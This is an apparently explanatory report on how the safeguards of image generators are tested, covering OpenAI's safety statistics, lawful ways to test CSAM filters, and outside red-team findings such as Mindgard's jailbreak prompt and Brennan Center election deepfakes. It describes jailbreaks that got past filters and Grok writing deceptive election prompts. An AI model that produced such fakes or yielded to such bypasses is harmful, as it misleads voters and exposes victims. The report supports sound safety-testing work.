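Many of the differences between models amount to a few pictures. The number of violations shown fell from four to one for sexual content and from one to zero for extremism. With only 39 extremism prompts, even a true rate of 7 percent would produce no violations about one time in 17. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample sizes limit the precision of the category results.

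The overall percentages also depend on the mix of prompts. Nearly 30 percent seem to belong to a miscellaneous category that includes religious satire, fabricated depictions of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards (jailbreaks), while only about 6 percent are sexual. The same system would have produced far more blocks if more of the prompts had been sexual.

### Why Images 2.0 has two different scores

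In September, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and the newer Sunburst together, and Sunburst did somewhat better, letting through 1.09 percent compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. Images 2.0 had let through 0.9 percent in April, but scores from separate tests aren't a reliable way to judge whether its safeguards got worse or whether Sunburst is less safe.

The two figures come from different tests. In April, OpenAI counted the violating images that both layers had missed and gave separate results for instant and thinking mode. In September, it reported whether each prompt ended in a harmless image, a block or a violation, and didn't specify which mode of Images 2.0 it had used. The safeguards and the grader may also have changed between the tests. OpenAI says it continuously improves the safety reasoning model and has moved from matching images against a list of categories to judging the actual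 risk of harm. Changing that standard can alter the score even if the images stay the same.

The apparent size of the September set suggests that OpenAI may have reused the April prompts. If so, the number of violations shown rose from 27 to 51, which is probably too large an increase to be chance. In that case, something else about the test must have changed, but the published figures don't show what. Only the comparison within the September card can support a conclusion about progress from 2.0 to 2.5.

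### When the danger is in the text of a picture

Images can also be dangerous because of the information they contain. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make dangerous biological substances, and had a bioweapons expert assess the results. In limited cases, the expert found the images accurate enough that they might help. This kind of test needs an expert because an ordinary judge might not be able to tell whether the information is correct.

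OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had high biological capability. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. It then tested this safeguard on 772 images and reported precision and recall comparable to those of its text safeguards, but did not give either figure.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it already used for language models. The image model drew a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither new model reached the company's threshold for high capability in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. It also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts for continued misuse.

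### What the cards leave out

OpenAI doesn't publish its test prompts. Withholding the ones that got past the filters is reasonable, but OpenAI also doesn't break the set down by language or type of request, so outsiders can't tell what the set covers. It also doesn't say whether it kept the test prompts separate from the material it used to improve the filters. If it trained the filters on earlier failures from the same set, the scores would overstate how well the filters handle new requests.

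The cards don't report a rate of false blocks, although OpenAI could have calculated part of it from the April run, because it knew which of the 2,427 harmless images the output check had flagged. If the check had wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, it would have raised about 121 false alarms and had a precision of 83 percent. Measuring the effect on ordinary users would also require harmless prompts, including risky-sounding ones like those of Cheng and colleagues. The September results are even less informative about false blocks, because they count every block as a success. OpenAI does discuss precision elsewhere, for example in the model card for its child-safety classifier (OpenAI, 2026).

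The test prompts are also fixed, whereas a determined attacker changes each request based on the last result. RISE, an outside program that does adapt, got confirmed violations from 3.3 percent of its nudity prompts on GPT-Image-2. OpenAI's "other" category includes some jailbreak attempts, but the image cards don't report their results separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers text models, has one section on jailbreaks and another on jailbreaks spread over several turns. A similar test for images could give an adaptive program a fixed number of attempts and report how often it succeeds.

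The cards also don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's card for the text model GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasting changes in forbidden content by simulating deployment, but the image cards have no equivalent. OpenAI could also measure the rate for images directly. If one image in 10,000 were a violation, a random sample of a million would contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. OpenAI's users make a million images in less than three minutes, but outsiders can't sample them.

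## Testing safeguards when the forbidden images may not be made

OpenAI runs several separate evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but the results tables in its Images 2.5 card don't include them. The most serious of these categories is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The usual way to test an image system requires making the forbidden images, but making or keeping CSAM is a crime in most of the world.

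### Where the usual method breaks down

To measure an attack success rate in this category, a tester would have to generate violating pictures, keep them while a judge examined them, and preferably have several people label them. The developer would then want copies to improve its output filter. Each step could be a separate offence. Deleting each picture immediately wouldn't solve the problem, because the tester would already have made it.

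The choice of judge is limited too. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM to its moderation tools, or suspected CSAM to its general moderation model. Only approved organisations may use its specialised classifier. These organisations need a way to review flagged material and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). A researcher working alone is unlikely to qualify.

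Even testers who aren't studying illegal images could generate one by accident, for example while checking filters for adult nudity, so they need legal advice and a reporting procedure before they start.

### A classifier tested on securely held evidence

OpenAI's specialised classifier, released on 16 November 2026, shows how much a developer can test without generating anything. It estimates whether an image is CSAM, even if the image is new. The older technique, hash matching, compares an image with digital fingerprints of known material, so it can't recognise a newly generated picture.

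OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with NCMEC's help, using access-controlled data from past cases, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The test images already existed as evidence, so the evaluation created no new ones.

OpenAI's model card separates this offline evaluation, on a fixed set of images, from an online one on images that users uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10 to about 19 percent, which fits OpenAI's statement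 that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison is relative, so it doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release:

- fal, which hosts image and video models, reported that reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- invideo AI, which makes video software, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
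- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations.

These figures can't be ranked against each other. The first is the precision of only the flags the classifier was surest about. The second depends on both whether the flags were right and when invideo AI bans people. The third is the recall for one kind of image, which a classifier could achieve while also flagging many harmless drawings.

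### Precision when true cases are rare

According to ROOST, the card explains that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, mainly because a test set needs many true cases to measure recall, while true cases are rare in real traffic.

In this invented example, a classifier catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless images. At the stricter threshold in the last column, it catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 0.01 percent.

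| | Test set | Live service | Live service, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless images | 1,000 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| True cases flagged | 900 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless images flagged | 10 | 9,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% | 41% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Precision falls sharply in the second column, although the error rates are the same as in the first. The stricter threshold gives reviewers a manageable queue, but it misses 30 true cases instead of 10.

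For the same reason, a precision measured on one service doesn't carry over to another. If fal's error rates stayed the same but true cases were ten times rarer, its precision would fall from 72 percent to about 20 percent. The harmless images on another service may also be different, which would change the error rates.

Recall on live traffic is even harder to measure. With the stricter threshold, the 30 missed cases are scattered among almost a million unflagged images. Someone who labelled 10,000 of those images at random would have about a 74 percent chance of finding none of the missed cases. Labelling unflagged images works for common violations, but here even a rough estimate would take several hundred thousand labels. A test set of securely held evidence is therefore the more practical way to measure recall, provided that it resembles what the service receives.

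### Children the classifier is more likely to miss

OpenAI broke its results down by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7 percent of the images tagged as showing Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the other groups.

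An overall recall figure could easily have hidden this. If recall were 61 percent on a tenth of a test set and 88 percent on the rest, overall recall would still be about 85 percent. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but would also send many more harmless ones to reviewers.

Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They point out that the company depends on data from others, and that a classifier trained on the UK's police database would probably perform differently. They also warn that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a crude guide to what is difficult for the classifier.

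The card also acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. It calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST praises this candour, but it has a stake in the classifier, which was built into its free review software at launch. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, is also from ROOST.

Still, nobody can tell whether rival products treat Black children better, because their makers don't publish comparable figures. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* blames this partly on a concentrated market, in which sellers have had little pressure to disclose anything. If customers now reject OpenAI's classifier because of the gap OpenAI disclosed, other companies will have a good reason to keep withholding their figures.

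### British law and authorised testers

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. A government factsheet of the same name describes the offence as targeting AI models optimised to create this material. An ordinary image product presumably falls outside that definition, but a tester's own tools may not. The offence covers programs, services and electronic information made or adapted to facilitate creating such images, which might include an automated tester trained on this category. The Act also extends the ban on abuse manuals to guidance about creating the images, so a detailed record of a successful test could also create legal risk. These provisions had not come into force as of late August 2026.

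A person charged with the image-generator offence has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The security services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences. A company could argue that its safety tests prevent crime, but it would be doing so after someone had brought charges. The crime-prevention defence also doesn't cover the older offences of making or possessing the images themselves.

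Ministers therefore proposed a separate scheme while the Act was still a bill. In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, described a "technology testing defence" that would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse imagery, as authorised testers.

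Under this plan, the defence depends on regulations and an authorisation from the government. Passing the Act did not create either, and it is unclear whether ministers have since authorised anyone, so a tester in the UK cannot assume protection without seeing both. The regulations would also have to settle practical matters, such as whether a tester may keep a picture as evidence of a fault and whether an authorised charity may show it to the developer.

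### The United States and the European Union

Title 18 of the US Code covers computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from those of a real minor, as well as altered pictures of an identifiable one. Section 1466A separately covers obscene images, even if the child doesn't exist. A narrow defence to possession applies to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. This could help a person who came across an image by accident, but not a team that set out to run hundreds of tests.

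Online companies must report to NCMEC any apparent CSAM they discover, and the law gives them some protection from liability for reporting and preserving it. That protection doesn't clearly extend to generating new material on purpose, and as of 2025 federal law had no general exemption for safety testers, whether they worked for the developer or independently.

The EU's Directive 2011/93 requires member states to criminalise producing and possessing this material, including realistic images. It applies to conduct "without right", and its preamble lets member states provide a defence for purposes such as science. Who may test therefore depends on national law. A team with permission in one country could commit an offence if a colleague opened the results in another. The EU was negotiating to replace the directive in 2025, so the rules may change.

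### Lawful substitutes

A developer without authorisation can test the parts of a system separately. It can send forbidden requests to the input filter with the image model disconnected, so no picture can result. It still needs legal advice about the written material. The output filter can run on evidence that an organisation such as NCMEC already holds.

These tests can't measure how often both filters fail on the same request. Suppose the input filter misses 10 percent of forbidden requests, and the output filter misses 15 percent of the pictures that all forbidden requests would produce. If the failures were independent, 1.5 percent of requests would get past both filters. But the figure could range from zero, if the failures never overlapped, to 10 percent, if the output filter missed every picture from a request that the input filter had missed. OpenAI could count the overlap for other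 categories because it had generated the pictures.

Held evidence may also look different from what an image model produces. This is a concern because Stable Diffusion's old filter did worse on AI-generated pictures than on photographs. OpenAI's card helps by reporting results for photographic and AI-generated material separately, but a future model may produce images unlike either set. Testing an output filter, even a perfect one, also doesn't measure what the model behind it can draw, and this limitation matters most for open-weight models.

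A developer can learn about the model itself by testing capabilities separately. Suppose the forbidden picture is a dog holding an umbrella. The tester asks for dogs and umbrellas in separate pictures, never together. If the model can't draw an umbrella, it probably can't draw the combination. If it draws both well, it may be able to combine them, but the test can't show how readily it would do so or whether safety training would stop it. For CSAM, the comparable tests would check for adult sexual content and for ordinary, harmless pictures of children, always separately. A poor result on either test is reassuring, but most general image models need to be able to draw children.

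Developers can also search the training data for known or suspected abuse images and remove them. Removal is worthwhile in any case, since the images show real victims. But detection is imperfect and the datasets are enormous, so developers can't guarantee that they have removed every such image. A model might also produce abuse images by combining things it learned from lawful pictures.

Testers can also try the same safeguards on a lawful category, such as adult nudity. This can reveal a broken connection between the filter and the image model, or a setting that someone has switched off. It can't show whether the filter correctly detects a child's age, which is what matters here.

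### Who should be allowed to test

The main argument for protected testing is that all of these substitutes leave the complete system untested. A developer that can't lawfully test its safeguards may first learn of a failure when an abuser finds it. The need also appears to be growing. The Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the British government. ROOST cautions that such figures reflect detection and reporting rather than the amount of abuse, so they don't prove that the amount doubled.

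Testing before release could find a fault while the developer can still retrain the model. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as wanting systems "made safe at the source", but reports that some campaigners thought more was needed. The government's announcement was about allowing tests, so a developer that would rather not know about faults could decline to run them.

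The case against wide access is also strong. Every successful test creates a new image, possibly with a real child's likeness, that someone could steal or leak. Abusers might apply for authorisation as a cover. An automated tester trained to elicit these images would itself be dangerous if misused, as RPG-RT is for other categories. Reviewing the results would also expose more people to traumatic material.

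A closed test could reduce some of these risks. The system would generate each picture on an isolated machine, have a classifier judge it, record the result and delete the picture before anyone saw it. This would still require legal authority, because the test would create the pictures. The results would also depend entirely on the classifier. OpenAI's classifier missed 38.7 percent of images of Black children on its test set, and a test using a classifier with that error rate would undercount failures affecting them. Trained reviewers would have to see at least a sample of the pictures to correct the count.

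That is a reason to authorise a small number of organisations that already handle such material under legal supervision. Developers would still need to take part, since they know their systems best, but a developer that tests only itself has an interest in finding few failures. A separately authorised charity could repeat some of the tests and publish the failure counts, the judge's error rates and the safeguards tested, without releasing the prompts or pictures.

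## Outside tests of released products and what changed afterwards

An outside tester usually needs only an ordinary account, as long as making the picture isn't itself a crime. Campaign groups, security companies and journalists tested several image products this way in 2026. Their tests are mostly less systematic than the academic studies, but they cover products that people were using at the time, and some of the testers checked again later for changes.

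### The same election prompts in spring and October

In spring 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to make fake evidence of election fraud with six image generators. It repeated the tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company showed real safety improvements.

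Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the first study, about its design. The team started from false claims that recur at every election, such as stuffed ballot boxes and fraudulent mail ballots. To show that someone could make fakes in bulk, they asked chatbots to write 100 image prompts. Most of the chatbots refused, but SpaceXAI's Grok wrote them. Norden said every image tool then produced at least "a decent number" of deceptive results, and some added convincing, unrequested details such as government seals.

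*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the fakes included a person pushing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. The table combines Ahmed's account of the retest with EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Product | Spring | October |
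|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons instead of realistic fakes |
| Gemini (Google) | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Fake election material | Little change |

Gemini and Meta AI got worse in different ways. Meta AI made something it had earlier refused to make, which suggests a weaker safeguard. Gemini's pictures may have become more realistic because Google improved the image model without changing the filters. The missing visible watermark is a change in labelling, and it matters because people can't see the invisible one. Most chatbots also failed to recognise the fakes when the team showed them the pictures, even when the same chatbot had made the picture.

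ChatGPT's spring results depended on which version the team used. The slower version, which reasons before it answers, would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark saying it was fictional. The faster version removed the mark on request. By October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused to make it. Testing only the slower version in spring would have made ChatGPT seem much safer than it was.

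Some refusals were only partial. When asked for a scene of ballot tampering, the image tool Runway drew nearly all of it but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Another company's editing tool then changed the mail back to ballots. A tester who sorts results into refused, harmless and violating would probably have counted Runway's picture as harmless, even though one easy edit made it a violation. Counting such near misses separately would be more informative.

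Norden said in August that the Brennan Center had contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the study, and that everyone had been "receptive" so far. The companies had only about two months to act before the retest, but the result suggests that a receptive response is weak evidence that a company will fix the problem. Norden also said that the website for the AI industry's 2024 promises about elections seemed to have disappeared.

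### What a second test can show

A single test can show that a product makes a certain kind of picture, and how companies compare at one moment. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too*, the Tow Center, a journalism research group, prompted six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest and found that restrictions varied. The results show which products were strict at the time, but not whether any was getting stricter.

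Repeating the test shows whether a product has improved or worsened. Meta AI refused in April but later produced the fake executive order, which looks like a regression. Companies have little reason to announce regressions, and the later test alone would have shown only a failure.

Repeating a test can also show whether a company's new policy is working. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested four generators with 40 prompts for *Fake Image Factories* and got election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65 percent, according to Dawn. Midjourney then adopted a policy against election disinformation, but *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) found that it was still producing misleading pictures of American and European politicians.

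ChatGPT improved between the spring and October tests, but two tests can't show why. In that time, the Brennan Center published its findings, OpenAI released Images 2.5, and the election came closer. OpenAI also added safeguards after an unrelated complaint about violent pictures. Any of these might explain the improvement.

The improvement may also be narrow. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits from such findings. Its result doesn't contradict the Brennan Center's, because the Brennan Center's published examples mostly concern how elections are run, while NewsGuard tested claims about candidates. OpenAI could have tightened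 its rules on election procedures but not on candidates. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT's latest generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

A tester can measure how narrow a fix is by keeping some prompts private. Suppose they split 100 prompts at random, show half to the company and keep the other half. In spring, 20 prompts in each half produce violations. In October, 2 of the shared prompts and 14 of the private ones do. Violations fell by 6 in the private half, which is the best estimate of the general improvement. They fell by 18 in the shared half, so about 12 of those 18 probably came from changes that helped only with prompts the company had seen. A tester who had shared all 100 prompts would have reported a 90 percent drop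 in violations.

### Chance, small samples and silent updates

Random variation in outputs can make an unchanged product look better or worse. Suppose a tester sends ten prompts to each of six tools, once in spring and once in October, and each prompt always has a 10 percent chance of producing a convincing fake. On average, about five prompts (60 × 0.9 × 0.1) will go from safe to fake, and about five will go the other way. Reporting only one of these groups would wrongly suggest that the safeguards had weakened or improved.

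Meta AI refused to make a fake executive order in April but made one in October. This single change is weak evidence of a general decline because it could be due to chance. Ten refusals in April followed by ten fake orders in October would be very hard to attribute to chance.

The evidence for ChatGPT is stronger, though Ahmed describes it without giving counts. If the spring version produced a realistic fake one time in five, ten prompts would produce none about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). But chance is unlikely to explain why the results became cartoons. The consistent new style suggests that OpenAI deliberately changed something.

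Small samples can also hide a real improvement, as they may have done in OpenAI's own comparison of its models. Midjourney's 65 percent corresponds to 26 of 40 prompts. If a retest had found 20 of 40, or 50 percent, the difference could still have been due to chance. The tester would need roughly 170 prompts in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size.

Companies can update a hosted product without telling anyone, so a test that lasts a week may cover two versions. A tester can watch for this by sending a few fixed prompts several times at the start and end of each day. If the responses shift suddenly, the tester should analyse the results from before and after the shift separately. The tester should also record the date, mode and account type.

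Testing a product on only two dates is not enough to credit a report with a change. Suppose a product's violation rate is 30 percent in March, 20 percent in May and 10 percent in July. A critical report comes out in August, and by October the rate is 5 percent. A tester with only the March and October figures might credit the report with the fall, although most of it happened before the report was published. Monthly tests would avoid this mistake, even if each was fairly small.

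### From Mindgard's report to OpenAI's new safeguards

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, had found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures (Graphic Online, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*). The BBC withheld the prompt but saw some of the pictures. One showed a dead young woman covered in blood, and another showed a frightened woman tied up and gagged.

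Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Mindgard's researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company took further action and announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". It also said that it uses several layers of protection, which combine automated systems with human review.

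After OpenAI reported a fix, Mindgard said that small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures, and it showed the BBC a new picture made by a different method. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI said it had added safeguards but did not claim to have blocked every method. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding that problems persist, but the BBC saw the new picture, which makes a complete fix unlikely.

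Nobody published a success rate from before or after the fix. Mindgard could have produced a new picture whether the fix had cut that rate from 80 percent to 2 percent, a large improvement, or only to 70 percent, which would be nearly worthless.

In July Mindgard told Axios that the same prompt also worked on Grok. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the researchers provided a video of it working over the weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. This explanation is plausible, because if each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would all fail about 60 percent of the time. SpaceXAI might also have changed Grok between the video and Axios' test. Mindgard and Axios could have distinguished these explanations by both sending the prompt many times during the same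 hour. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios.

It is also less clear that all of Grok's pictures broke a rule. SpaceXAI warns users in its terms that some requests may lead to sexual or violent content, so a nude picture that would violate ChatGPT's rules may be acceptable on Grok.

### A patch or a repair

A patch stops the reported request and perhaps its close copies, while a repair removes the underlying weakness, so that unreported requests that rely on it also stop working. Suppose someone reports one odd request that makes the service that forbids umbrellas draw them. This table shows invented results for three possible fixes. The first three rows give umbrella counts, and the last gives the number of false blocks.

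| Test | Before | Patch | Broad block | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported request, sent 20 times | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 new wordings of it | 70 | 62 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 other requests that exploit the same weakness | 55 | 55 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 similar but harmless requests | 2 | 2 | 35 | 3 |

All three fixes stop the reported request, so a developer who retests only that request can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, the developer can also test new wordings, which can get past the patch, and harmless requests, which the broad block can wrongly stop. The broad block protects fairly well but would annoy many users.

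Mindgard's follow-up resembles the second row. Its new pictures are consistent with a patch, but could also be consistent with a repair, since even the repaired service draws four umbrellas. A single success proves that a fix is incomplete, but measuring how incomplete requires a success rate.

A developer is unlikely to reduce the success rate of these attacks to zero. The BBC notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested in 2025. It may be more realistic to judge a fix by how much work the next successful attack takes. If the same testers needed ten minutes before the fix and three days after it, the fix was good, even though they succeeded both times.

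The images Mindgard received presumably passed OpenAI's output check as well as its prompt checks. Blocking the prompt would not fix the output check. OpenAI didn't specify in its statement which layer it had strengthened. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* reports that the company was also working on the underlying behaviour that the prompt exploited. If that is right, OpenAI saw the first safeguards as a stopgap.

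### When the tool edits a photograph

In July 2026 AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates AI systems, reported on the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and running apps built on them. Seven of the nine produced a fake nude from a basic request, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, to Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online content, and to Arcom, the French media regulator. The referral does not establish that anyone broke the law.

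Nine tools is a small sample for estimating how many editing tools fail in general. Even if the nine had been chosen at random, seven failures would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. But AI Forensics chose the most-used tools, so the result matters because many people use these nine. The result also counts tools rather than pictures, so a tool that fails once in 50 attempts would count the same as one that fails every time.

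A text-to-image model can draw a recognisable private person only if it has learned their face, which is unlikely for most people. An image-editing model is given the face in the request, so almost anyone with a photograph online could become a victim. The photograph also doesn't show whether the person agreed to the edit. A low failure rate on text prompts therefore shows little about how the same company's editing model will behave, and testers need to measure the two separately. They should use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part, or faces of people who don't exist.

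It is also less obvious who should fix such a tool. Hugging Face can remove an app, the app's maker can add filters, and the model's developer can train the next version to resist such edits. Removing an app is fast, but if its model is open-weight, someone else can put the same model into a new app the next day. A repeat test should therefore cover both the original nine tools and the nine most popular at the time. Users would be no better protected if the original nine all passed or had disappeared but seven of the new nine failed.

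### Reporting a weakness

Software companies have established ways of receiving reports about security flaws, and often pay for them, but reports about harmful pictures fit this system less well. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative (2023), which buys and reports software flaws, told OpenAI about a way around ChatGPT's rules on describing people in pictures. OpenAI replied that its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports, did not cover this kind of weakness, and promised to pass the report to the right team. The Zero Day Initiative then published an advisory.

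Reports of more conventional security flaws can get a better response. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a leak of data between ChatGPT users, reported through the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd. OpenAI fixed the leak and paid $2,000, but only after the report was reopened. These are only two cases, and OpenAI's rules may have changed since 2023. But along with the automated reply to Mindgard, they suggest that a tester reporting a harmful picture can have more trouble reaching a person than one reporting a data leak.

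Mindgard published an earlier finding 22 days after reporting it to OpenAI. *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a weakness that allowed sexualised pictures of both invented and real people. Mindgard found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. Waiting longer gives the company more time to fix a weakness, but leaves people exposed to a danger they don't know about. Testers can ease this conflict by publicly describing the harm without the prompt, as the BBC did.

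When the same prompt works on several companies' products, telling only one company leaves users of the other products exposed. A tester who finds a weakness in one product should try it on the main competing products and report it to all the affected companies before publishing.

### Legal protection for testers

OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, so testers who do what Mindgard did risk losing their accounts, even if they report everything they find. Companies can reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules.

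The law gives outside testers only partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. Companies can still close testers' accounts or sue them, and the policy may not cover this kind of testing, since a picture that breaks a content rule may not count as a security flaw. In 2024 US copyright officials declined to exempt generative AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because they thought the ban wasn't the main obstacle to that research. In Britain, where Mindgard is based, the Computer Misuse Act had no specific defence for good-faith researchers as of 2025. Sending prompts through an ordinary account is much less likely to be a crime than breaking into a server, so for most testers losing the account is probably a more immediate danger than prosecution.

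A safe harbour from the company wouldn't protect someone who ends up with an illegal image. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that further testing would probably produce material that would get the police involved.

The United States also lacks a framework that requires social media platforms to assess risks or disclose information, according to EconoTimes's summary of findings by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. The institute found that outside researchers have little or no access to the platforms' AI systems. Testers therefore depend largely on what each company offers voluntarily. At a minimum, a tester needs a named contact, written permission to test within stated limits, and notice when a fix is ready, so that the tester can run new variations before the company announces that it has solved the problem.
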